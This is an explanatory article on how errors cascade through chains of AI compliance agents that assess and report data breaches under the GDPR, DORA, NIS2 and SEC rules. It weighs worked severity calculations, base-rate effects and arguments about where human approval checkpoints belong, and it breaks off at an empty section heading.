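# Error cascades in chains of automated compliance agents that run without human checkpoints

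## What compliance agents do and how one sets off another

A compliance agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a step of legal or regulatory compliance and can use software tools, for example to search a log, open a case or submit a form. A company can use such agents after a security incident, when it has to establish whether an alert from its monitoring software is real, whether anyone took personal data, how much harm may follow, which laws require a notice, and what the notice should contain. Security analysts, privacy officers and lawyers have traditionally divided this work.

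When several agents work in a chain, one agent's output can start the next without a person in between, so an early mistake becomes an input to later steps. If it causes errors there, the result is an error cascade. In incident reporting, a cascade ends with the company treating a reportable event as not reportable (a false negative) or the reverse (a false positive). The usual safeguard is a human checkpoint, where the chain stops until a person approves, changes or rejects the result. Each checkpoint takes time, however, and some legal deadlines are measured in hours.

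### A chain of five agents

A hypothetical bank has its headquarters and stock listing in New York and a subsidiary in Dublin that serves customers across the EU. At two in the morning, the subsidiary's monitoring software raises an alert because an account that normally runs nightly backups has copied 40,000 files to an unknown address. Five compliance agents handle the alert.

| Agent | Task | Output in the bank's case |
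|---|---|---|
| Triage | Separate real incidents from false alarms | Probable data theft |
| Classification | Identify the data involved | Customer names, addresses and account numbers |
| Severity | Rate the likely harm to customers and to the bank | High |
| Legal duty | Compare the facts with each notification law | Notify the data protection authority, the financial supervisor and the customers; assess the US filing |
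| Filing | Draft the notices and submit them | Completed forms and receipts |

Classification, severity and legal duty make up the breach assessment, which determines whether an event is a breach, how severe it is and who must be told. The severity agent often uses a formula that combines scores for the type of data and for how easily someone could identify the people in it, so its result depends heavily on the classification agent's answer.

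The five agents work from different material. The triage agent has the raw logs, while the classification agent may open a few hundred of the 40,000 files. The filing agent typically receives a page of labels and summaries, which it has to turn into a fluent notice, whatever the logs contained. A large company's monitoring software can raise thousands of alerts for every incident that ends in a notice, so most cases end at triage and never reach the other four agents.

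### Triggers and handoffs

A trigger is an output or event that starts another agent without human action. In a handoff, one agent's output becomes another's input. Builders can connect agents in several ways, which differ in who could notice a mistake.

In an event-driven design, the triage agent publishes a message such as "incident confirmed" to a queue, and every agent subscribed to that type of message starts. The triage agent has no record of which agents acted on the message. If it later withdraws the confirmation, it has to publish a second message, and the withdrawal works only if each subscriber is programmed to handle withdrawals.

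A tool call works more like a function in a computer program. The legal duty agent might call the classification agent to check whether the files include health data, wait for the answer, and continue. The calling agent has both the question and the answer, so it could compare the answer with the rest of the case if its instructions include that step.

In many systems, an orchestrator, which is either software or another agent, decides which agent runs next and what input it receives. A simple orchestrator follows a fixed table, which might tell it to run the severity agent if the classification is "personal data" and otherwise close the case. Others leave the choice to a language model, which copes better with unusual cases but adds another judgement that can go wrong. A system can also let participants refuse the orchestrator's requests. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing*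 (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) builds on Brane, a system that lets hospitals and other institutions analyse data jointly without pooling it. Brane's orchestrator sends the institutions only metadata, and each institution may refuse or restrict a data transfer that the orchestrator requests. The paper's system is a research prototype and does not deal with breach reports, but a severity agent could likewise reject a handoff that lacks a link to the evidence.

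The remaining mechanism is a change in a shared case record. The agents all read and write one file in the company's ticketing system, and changing a field starts the agent that monitors it. When the classification agent sets "personal data" to "no", the severity agent does not start. Other agents that consult the record, such as one that prepares the monthly report to the board, also use the "no". The record holds the value and perhaps a time stamp, but unless the builder added a field for it, the record does not show whether the value came from a careful reading of the files or from a guess based on their names.

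The information one agent hands to the next matters as much as the handoff mechanism. A handoff may contain only a label, or it may also include a confidence score, a short explanation, and links to the underlying log entries or files. Even when it has links, the receiving agent may not open them, because reading 40,000 files again would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Agents also tend to drop doubts when they summarize. "Probably test data, though some account numbers look genuine" can become "test data" in the next agent's summary, and the agent after that can't tell that the classification was ever in doubt.

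### Where a person may come in

Companies use the term "human oversight" for different arrangements. With approval before action, the filing agent prepares the notice, but nothing leaves the company until a privacy officer agrees. Only this arrangement is a human checkpoint in the sense used above. With review afterwards, the chain runs to its end and a person reads the result later, perhaps the next morning. The reviewer can start a correction but cannot prevent the filing.

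Sampling means that a person examines a fraction of the cases, so its value depends on how common the errors are. Suppose the triage agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month, ten of them wrongly, and an analyst rechecks a random 5%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If a faulty update caused 500 wrong closures, the same sample would contain about 25 of them. Sampling can therefore reveal an agent that is making many errors, but it is likely to overlook a single missed breach. The last possibility is no review at all, which may be a deliberate choice for low-risk cases or an unplanned gap between two products that different departments bought.

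One chain can contain all of these at different points, and the arrangement can change easily. In the prototype by Kokash and colleagues, a researcher reviews each institution's request to join a project and approves or rejects it. After approval, the platform sends the institution its software and generates a data use agreement. The design also allows an AI assistant or a policy evaluation agent to take over the review. If one does, the human checkpoint becomes a trigger, and the rest of the process looks the same.

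### Legal tests and deadlines

The bank's chain has to apply several laws at once, each with its own test and deadline. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers it in finance. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events.

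| Rule | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (notice to the authority) | Any personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| GDPR, Article 34 (notice to the people concerned) | The breach is likely to result in a high risk to them | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident: actual or possible severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that notification |
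| DORA, Article 19 and its technical standards | A "major" incident involving information technology | Initial notice within 4 hours of classification as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; intermediate report 72 hours after the initial notice; final report a month after the intermediate one |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company determines that the incident is material |

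The Dublin subsidiary reports under DORA instead of NIS2 because EU law gives precedence to the financial sector's own rules. A hospital or a power company would report under NIS2. The GDPR applies whenever personal data is involved, and it also requires a company to keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those it does not report. Violating Article 33 or 34 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

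All of these tests use terms that require judgement. DORA comes closest to a checklist. An incident is major if it has affected critical services and also either involved a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or crossed at least two thresholds for measures such as the number of clients, the duration and the cost. The American test is looser. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An agent can count clients from a database, but whether investors would care about 40,000 files depends on the bank's size, what it has told them before and what the thief does next.

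The deadlines also run from different events. Under the GDPR and NIS2, they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. DORA's four-hour limit runs from when the company classifies the incident as major, and the SEC's four business days run from when the company determines that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay after discovery. An agent's label can therefore start a legal deadline. If the severity agent classifies the bank's incident as major at three in the morning, the initial notice under DORA is due at seven, and a checkpoint before filing requires someone at the bank who is awake and authorised to decide. If the agent wrongly classifies the incident as minor, the four-hour period does not start.

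The GDPR does not settle whether software output counts as a company's "awareness" of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, treats a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. At the bank, the triage agent produces its label within minutes of the alert, but the first employee may not open the case until half past eight. A cautious company would count from the label, which shortens the time available for review by more than six hours.

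### The proposed change to the GDPR

The 72-hour deadline and the test for when a breach must be reported may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025), companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority, would notify it only of higher-risk breaches, and would use a common EU template. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* explains that this would raise the threshold for telling the authority to match the one for telling individuals. The Commission also proposed a single EU portal for incident reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws.

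For a chain of agents, the higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. At present, a company must report a breach that poses some risk, but not a high one, to the authority but not to the people affected. If a severity agent wrongly lowers a rating from "high" to "medium", the customers aren't notified, but the authority still is, and it can order the company to inform them. Under the proposal, the same error would leave both the customers and the authority without notice.

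The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. The position keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026). But White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected the single portal and want an entry point in each country. A filing agent would then need to work with up to 27 portals.

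Parliament has been slower. Its page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the committees for industry and for civil liberties as jointly responsible. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy alone. On 24 November 2026, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin wrote in its *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* that negotiations could begin once Parliament had adopted a position. Even a vote in the following days would only have opened those negotiations, so in early December 2026 the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold are still the law.

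A legal duty agent has to get this right too, and some of what it finds online could mislead it. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, wrote in a summary of the proposal that the maximum reporting time "moves from 72 to 96 hours". It is clear from the full article that this change is only proposed, but an agent that retrieves only that sentence could set the bank's deadline a day late, and the filing agent would have no reason to question the date.

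### How much of the chain runs today

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) defines "automated compliance" as the hypothesis that future AI systems will be able to automate many core compliance tasks. The term is common in this field and can easily suggest more than exists today. O’Keefe and Frazier expect these future systems to monitor for security incidents, disclose them to regulators and consumers, keep up with changes in the law and correspond with regulators. These tasks cover most of the five-agent chain. The attraction is lower cost, and the paper cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

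O'Keefe and Frazier also see limits to automation. Some tasks inherently need human input, some are physical, and software cannot shorten a months-long waiting period set by law. They are therefore more reserved than the law professor Paul Ohm, whose 2025 essay on the subject predicts compliance costs close to zero. They claim much less about the present, noting that compliance professionals report benefits from AI tools and that many companies say they can automate core tasks. They advise readers to treat the companies' claims with scepticism because the companies are looking for customers.

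Companies already sell products for single steps of the chain, most visibly triage. In February 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced a triage function for its Charlotte AI assistant and claimed that it agreed with the decisions of the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time. Customers set the limits within which the function may act by itself. The agreement rate is weak evidence that the function misses few incidents, because if 98 of every 100 alerts are harmless, a program that closes every alert would also agree with the analysts 98% of the time.

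A month later Microsoft announced an agent for its Defender software that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. It closes the false alarms and passes the malicious emails to analysts. The same announcement included an agent from OneTrust, a maker of privacy software, that analyses a company's data breach and gives its privacy team guidance on what the law requires. This agent handles part of the severity and legal duty steps and leaves the decision and the filing to the team.

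In these products, people mostly see only the cases already identified as problems. An analyst sees the email that Microsoft's agent flags as malicious, and a privacy officer sees the incident that somebody has already recognised as a breach. Cases that an agent closes as harmless may not be checked again unless the company arranges it. None of the three products, as their makers announced them, submits a notice to an authority. A company that wanted the full chain without checkpoints would have to connect such products itself, so the five-agent chain is best understood as a combination of existing parts, not as common practice.

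Some regulators are also automating how they handle the information they receive. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, alongside the judgement of its supervisors. The FCA's 2026/27 work programme also includes using generative AI to improve its triage of information from firms. These plans do not mention breach notices. If a regulator did sort breach notices this way, a false one from an automated chain could affect its priorities before anyone at the firm or the regulator had read it.

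## How one wrong label leads to a wrong breach report

### The sick-leave spreadsheet

In this invented case, an HR officer at the bank's Dublin subsidiary wants to email joining instructions for a mentoring programme to twelve people at other companies, but she attaches the wrong file. Its first worksheet lists 640 employees with their departments and office extensions. Another worksheet, titled "Q3 notes", gives the reason for each employee's latest sick leave, including back surgery, depression and treatment for alcoholism. The software that monitors outgoing mail raises an alert, and the five agents start work.

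The triage agent correctly confirms that personal data has reached the wrong people. The classification agent should label the file "health data", but if it reads only the first worksheet, it will choose "simple contact data".

The severity agent applies a formula from ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data breaches* (2013). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it developed the method with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities:

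severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances

The data type scores 1 for simple data such as names and contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health. An assessor may adjust these scores to fit the context, and if a file contains several types, the highest score counts. Ease of identification runs from 0.25 to 1 in four steps. Four circumstances can each add up to 0.5: loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity, loss of availability and malicious intent. A result below 2 is low, from 2 to just under 3 medium, from 3 to just under 4 high, and 4 or more very high.

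For the bank's email, the circumstances add 0.25, which is ENISA's score for personal data wrongly emailed to a number of known recipients. Ease of identification takes more judgement. In ENISA's examples, a full name scores 0.5 across a country where few people share it, 0.75 in a small city where few or none do, and 1 when it comes with a date of birth and an email address. A single company is most like the small city, so 0.75 is reasonable.

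The severity is 4 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.25 (high) with the correct label and 1 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0 (low) with the wrong one. The table shows how much the label changes the severity if the severity agent chooses a different score for ease of identification.

| Ease of identification | Labelled health data | Labelled simple contact data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 (low) | 0.5 (low) |
| 0.5 | 2.25 (medium) | 0.75 (low) |
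| 0.75 | 3.25 (high) | 1.0 (low) |
| 1 | 4.25 (very high) | 1.25 (low) |

Every row under the wrong label has low severity. Even a careful severity agent therefore can't correct the classification agent's mistake unless it also checks the label.

### From a severity score to a legal duty

The legal duty agent needs a rule that turns severity scores into duties. Suppose the bank has told it to record low-severity breaches internally, to notify the data protection authority of medium ones, and to notify both the authority and the people concerned of high or very high ones. The email has not interrupted any banking service, so the bank's reporting duties depend on the GDPR.

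| Agent | If the label is "health data" | If the label is "simple contact data" |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.25, high | 1.0, low |
| Legal duty | Notify the authority within 72 hours and the 640 employees without undue delay | Enter the breach in the internal register; no notice |
| Filing | Drafts and sends both notices | Does not start |

The bank devised this rule itself. ENISA warned that its scores are meant only for use in the formula and do not indicate legal consequences. It suggested that companies and authorities could use the severity level to decide whether to inform individuals, but left it to the authorities to set the cut-off. The method also dates from 2013, when the GDPR was still a draft.

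The legal test is based on risk, which depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises in its breach notification guidelines that companies should consider damage likely when a breach involves health data. It mentions ENISA's method only as something companies may find useful when planning their response to breaches. For the sick-leave spreadsheet, the guidelines and the formula both support notifying the authority, but they can lead to different decisions. If the spreadsheet had contained staff numbers instead of names, ease of identification might have been 0.25 and the severity 1.25. The bank's rule would then have required no notice, even though the label was correct and the file contained health data.

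The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, has adapted ENISA's method to add the three scores instead of multiplying two of them, and calls the result advisory. With this formula, the correctly labelled spreadsheet would score 4 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 5.0 and the mislabelled one 2.0. A score of 2.0 is medium on ENISA's bands, so under its own rule the bank would report the breach to the authority despite the wrong label. Whether the classification error leads to a missed report therefore depends partly on the formula, which neither agent chose.

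The score for circumstances also does not reflect whether the company can trust the recipient. Both a long-standing payroll supplier and a stranger at another company are "known recipients" and add 0.25. The EDPB distinguishes recipients whom the company can trust to return or destroy the data because of an ongoing relationship with them. Such trust may remove the likelihood of risk, and with it the duty to notify. The twelve people in the mentoring programme have no such relationship with the bank. If the email had gone to the bank's payroll supplier instead, a privacy officer might reasonably have decided against sending any notice, even with the data labelled correctly, but the bank's rule would still have required two.

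### The opposite error

The following week, the same officer sends the wrong people a list of employees who can stand in for absent colleagues. It contains names, departments and extensions. Because the file is called "sickness cover", the classification agent labels it health data. The severity agent again calculates 3.25 instead of the correct 1.0, and the filing agent notifies the authority and every employee on the list.

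A GDPR notice has to describe the likely consequences of the breach and what the company is doing about them. The filing agent has only the label "health data", so it writes about possible discrimination and damage to reputation, and includes advice for the employees. The agent has done its own task well, but none of what it wrote applies to the actual data, which is a list of telephone extensions.

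Because of this error, the employees worry for nothing, the authority has to open a file, and the bank has made a false statement to its regulator. The EDPB says the threshold for telling individuals is higher partly to avoid "notification fatigue", since people who receive too many warnings may stop reading them. But the damage is mostly reversible. The bank can send the authority the corrected facts, and there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to have been a breach.

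### Why a missed breach stays hidden

The people who receive a false breach report can compare it with information from outside the chain of agents. The notice to the employees must name a contact point, so anyone who knows that the list contained only telephone extensions can call and object. The authority may ask which medical details leaked.

A missed breach produces only an entry in the bank's internal register. The filing agent does not start, no employee receives a letter, and the authority has no file to check. The 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority passes without anybody at the bank knowing that it applied. The authority may ask to see the register, and the EDPB recommends that a company record its reasons whenever it decides not to notify. In the sick-leave case, the legal duty agent would write that the file contained only business contact details, that it went to twelve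 known recipients and that the severity was 1.0. An inspector who read this entry would find its reasoning sound. The only mistake is in the premise about the file's contents, and the inspector would need the original attachment to find it.

The mistake may still be discovered if the HR officer notices what she sent, or if one of the twelve recipients knows somebody on the list. The EDPB expects companies to reassess the risk when circumstances change. An automated chain will do so only if its builder has programmed it to reopen closed cases. Finding reports that should exist but do not is a separate engineering problem.

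False reports are easier to notice than missed breaches, which also distorts what a company learns about its agents. If the bank counts errors from complaints and the authority's questions, it will find many false reports and hardly any missed breaches. It may then conclude that the chain is too cautious and tell the classification agent to require stronger evidence before using the label "health data". Complaints and counted errors then fall, but the chain misses more breaches, which the bank's count leaves out.

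### What gets lost between the agents

In the sick-leave case, the classification agent may have had good reason to be uncertain about its label. Suppose it gave "simple contact data" a probability of 70% and "health data" 30%, because it had detected a second worksheet that it had not read. If its output field holds only one label, it enters the more probable one, and the severity agent receives "simple contact data" just as it would if the probability were 99%.

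Passing on the expected severity would not solve this, because 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.25 = 1.675, which is still low. For the legal test, the important fact is the 30% chance that outsiders are reading about 640 people's illnesses. Given that chance, the bank could hardly call a risk unlikely. The EDPB tells companies to notify if in doubt, but the legal duty agent cannot follow this advice if the chain dropped the doubt two steps earlier.

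An alternative is to keep the score and have people review the middle range. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, built such a system for contract clauses. A model scores each clause on whether it satisfies a compliance rule, and two thresholds divide the scores into automatic rejection, human review and automatic approval. Atri chose the thresholds so that no more than 2% of the automatic decisions would be wrong on the tuning data. On new data, a version that decided 96.6% of the clauses automatically got 3.18% of those wrong, compared with 3.02% when there was no review range. Setting the uncertain cases aside therefore did not make the remaining decisions more accurate, as Atri acknowledges. Including a score in a handoff is useful only if the cases the model gets wrong tend to score in the middle range.

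A summary can leave out evidence as well as doubt. ENISA's method allows simple data to score 3 if its source lets a reader guess at someone's health, as with a customer list from a pharmacy for diabetics. Everything in the handoff summary was accurate, but it omitted the words "from the absence register". With those words, the severity agent could have raised the data type to 3 and calculated 3 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.5. That is medium severity, so under the bank's rule the authority would have received a notice.

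Agents that receive a label tend to build on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent based on a language model typically accepts flawed input as valid, where a human colleague might question a strange result. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent orders materials for 105,000 units, another rearranges the factory schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. The example shows how an error can spread, but not how often this happens.

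The consultancy Kroll describes errors passing from agent to agent in a similar way and contrasts this with older software, which tends to stop with an error message. Nothing in the bank's chain triggers such a message, because "simple contact data" is a permitted value in the field and a format check will accept it.

Words can also change meaning between agents. In another example by Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that power is fully restored and tells residents to use electricity as normal, which overloads the substation. In the bank's chain, "low" also changes meaning. The severity agent uses it for a number below 2, but the legal duty agent's instructions use it to mean "unlikely to result in a risk", a legal conclusion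 that the severity agent never examined.

By the end, the label appears in the classification record, the severity calculation, the legal reasoning and the register. Only one agent looked at the file, and only at half of it, but a reader could mistake the four entries for four separate confirmations. Reid and colleagues warn of a related effect in groups of agents that exchange messages, where agreement can grow with each step even though no agent was confident at the start.

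A shared record can spread the error to later cases. Suppose the bank keeps a catalogue of its files so that agents don't have to read the same document twice, and the classification agent lists the spreadsheet there as contact data. A month later, someone copies the file to a private laptop. The agents look it up in the catalogue, find "contact data" and rate the new incident low within seconds. If eight later incidents involve the same file, one hurried reading leads to nine wrong assessments, including the original. The assessments will also look consistent with one another, which an auditor may take as a good sign.

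The last step makes the result look more reliable than it is. In *Risk assessment made simple*, a small web tool based on ENISA's method, the user selects a data type, chooses the scores and writes down the reasoning, and can then get a "polished PDF report". The PDF for the sick-leave spreadsheet would look equally polished whether the data type was 1 or 4. A language model makes this problem worse because it also writes fluent reasoning, in the right legal vocabulary, for whichever label it receives.

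Official forms may add to the problem. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification*, which was open for public comment until August 2026, is meant for an online tool with predefined answers and rules that request some information only when necessary. This spares companies irrelevant questions, but if a filing agent wrongly selects an answer that excludes health data, the form could omit later questions that might have exposed the mistake.

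### Five steps at 95%

A common way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the accuracies of its steps. If each of the five agents is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). With ten steps, this falls to about 60%. For all five agents to be right in 95% of cases, each would need to be about 99% accurate.

Real chains can do better than 77%. Some errors don't affect the outcome. If the severity agent calculates 3.5 instead of 3.25, the severity is still high and the same notices go out. A later agent may also detect a contradiction and correct it. And errors are rarely independent, because the same confusing cases tend to cause errors at several steps. If each of the five agents is 95% accurate within the chain, between 75% and 95% of cases will have no errors at any step. The share is 95% if all five agents fail on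 the same cases, and 75% if they always fail on different ones, because the five 5% failure rates then add up to 25%.

Chains do worse than 75% when their agents are less accurate than the test results suggested. Developers usually test an agent on complete and correct inputs, but in the chain it receives a summary from the agent before it. If the first agent stays at 95% accuracy but the poorer inputs reduce the other four to 90%, the chain is correct in 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 62% of cases. Handoffs can also fail. If each of the four loses or garbles something essential in 1% of cases, the original 77% falls to 74%. An average can also hide poor accuracy on the cases that matter. An agent may score 95% overall because most files are easy to classify, yet be right only half the time on spreadsheets with something important on the second worksheet.

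The 77% is therefore a rough starting point, and only measurement can show whether errors in a given chain grow or fade. The figure also combines false reports and missed reports, and separating them requires knowing how rare reportable breaches are.

### Many events, few breaches

Suppose the bank's chain assesses 10,000 events in a year, of which 50 are reportable breaches. The chain as a whole recognises 95% of those breaches and wrongly reports 2% of the other events.

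| | Chain files a report | Chain files no report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Not reportable | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

The bank files about 247 reports, and about 199 of them, or 81%, are false, even though the chain reaches the right result for 98% of all events. Breaches are so rare that the 2% of other events wrongly reported outnumber the 95% of breaches correctly reported. For half of the reports to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%. For nine out of ten to be true, it would have to fall to around 0.05%, or one event in 1,900.

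Atri's results show that a real system can also have high accuracy but raise mostly false alarms when positive cases are rare. Only about 0.6% of the contract clauses in the test were positive, meaning that they matched the rule. One version of the model, trained to give positive examples extra weight, found 97.5% of them with an overall accuracy of 97%, but only 17.4% of the clauses it flagged were positive. The other 83% or so were false alarms, close to the share in the bank's example. The model was classifying contract clauses, so the figures do not measure how well a model would recognise breaches.

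The version without the extra weight had higher accuracy, at 99.1%, but found only 20% of the positive clauses. In 10,000 clauses with 60 positives, it would find 12, miss 48 and raise about 35 false alarms, while the weighted version would miss one or two and raise about 280 false alarms. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the model that misses four out of five positive clauses. A program that flagged nothing would score even higher, at 99.4%.

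If the severity, legal duty and filing agents all start from the label they receive, they do not test the event again, and the 199 false reports remain at the end of the five-agent chain. A second test with the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors would reduce the false reports to about four and keep 45 of the true ones.

The company can instead make the chain stricter about what it reports. Suppose a new threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.5%, but the chain then recognises only 80% of reportable breaches. It now files about 50 false reports and 40 true ones a year, so 45% of its reports are true instead of 19%. The authority asks fewer questions and employees receive fewer groundless letters. But missed breaches rise from two or three a year to ten, and the only record of each is a well-argued entry in the register.

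## Three views on where checks belong

To reduce false reports and missed breaches at the same time, a company needs more accurate agents or a check that finds their mistakes. Writers disagree about what that check should be. Some want a person to approve every step with legal effect. Others expect machine checks to replace most human checkpoints. A third group would leave the legal decision to fixed rules and use language models only to read documents and extract facts. Few hold any of these views strictly. For example, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends measures that fit all three.

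### A person approves every step with legal effect

The main argument for human approval is accountability. The ICO, in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on AI agents, writes that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for their use of personal information, even if they try to blame the software for errors. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), takes the report's message to be that agents must fit into existing data protection law. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argue that a company keeps all its legal duties when it delegates work to AI. They would have companies supervise agents much as they supervise employees, and back up written instructions with technical limits such as approval gates. If the bank has to answer for a breach notice,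 someone with the authority to answer for it should read it before it is sent.

Approval also gives the people affected by a decision someone who can reconsider it. UK law requires organisations to tell people about important automated decisions and gives them the right to contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. A privacy officer who approved a notice can explain it to an employee who objects, and correct it if the employee is right. If nobody at the bank read the notice, whoever handles the objection has to reconstruct the case from the agents' records.

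The ICO points out that a language model predicts text from probabilities and can invent or misread facts convincingly. It uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for false information that one agent stores in a database or passes to other agents. It warns that a long series of automated decisions could give people fewer chances to correct false information.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that agents' competence is uneven in ways that are hard to predict. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices.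 The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. If competence is this uneven, an agent's good record on ordinary files is weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual one, and a person reviewing that file may notice that something is odd.

Regulators' guidance from 2026 supports human approval only at certain points. The AEPD advises companies to require it before high-impact actions, including those that may create legal liability, and before irreversible ones such as sending communications. It also advises requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database unrelated to its task. A breach notice meets at least two of these criteria, because the bank cannot unsend it and its content can create liability. Singapore's technology regulator, the IMDA, likewise recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular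 audits of whether human oversight still works.

The AEPD also says that an effective reviewer needs the authority to change the result, training in what the system can and cannot do, and independence from pressure to agree. The reviewer also needs enough time for each decision and access to relevant facts that the system did not consider. For decisions that greatly affect people's rights, two people may need to check separately. The AEPD warns companies against blaming the reviewer when the fault lies in the design.

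How much work this creates depends on what counts as a step with legal effect. If the bank's privacy officer approves only the chain's outgoing notices, she reviews roughly 247 a year, or about one per working day. But a decision not to notify also has legal effect. If she approves decisions not to notify as well, she must review all 10,000 events, or about 40 per working day, which would take ten hours a day at fifteen minutes each.

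### Whether the law requires a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The AEPD explains that an effect can be significant if it changes someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Using an agent does not by itself bring a company under Article 22.

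A breach-assessment agent will usually fall outside Article 22, which is mainly about decisions on individuals, such as refusing a loan, because the agent determines what the company must do after an event. One of the 640 employees could argue that the decision not to notify her was significant because it kept her from protecting herself, but this stretches the wording. Article 22 would apply much more clearly to an agent that went on to suspend the HR officer who sent the email.

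For the kinds of decisions Article 22 covers, putting a person at the end of the chain may not be enough to avoid it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. A reviewer who merely confirms the agents' output might therefore make no legal difference.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, requires providers to design them so that people can understand their limits, remain alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, but for remote biometric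 identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposal that would change the GDPR's deadline, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

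Even then, most breach-assessment agents will probably not count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but become high-risk only through EU product law or an intended use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III. Breach assessment is not one of those areas. The closest to the legal duty agent's work is the administration of justice, which includes systems that help apply the law to facts, but only for courts and similar bodies. The Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure area, which might otherwise cover a power company's triage agent.

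The same software can still become high-risk through another use. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so the bank's mail-monitoring agent could fall under it if the bank also used the agent to rate how careful its employees are. General-purpose agents may also count as high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest such uses are feasible.

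American securities law is more direct and requires an officer of the company to sign Form 8-K. The law is less specific about the bank's other notices. Article 24 of the GDPR requires appropriate measures and the ability to demonstrate compliance, so the bank may choose its checks but must be able to defend them. More detailed advice may follow in the UK, where the ICO (2026) announced in May that its 2026/27 work would include dedicated guidance on agentic AI.

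### Machine checks replace most human checkpoints

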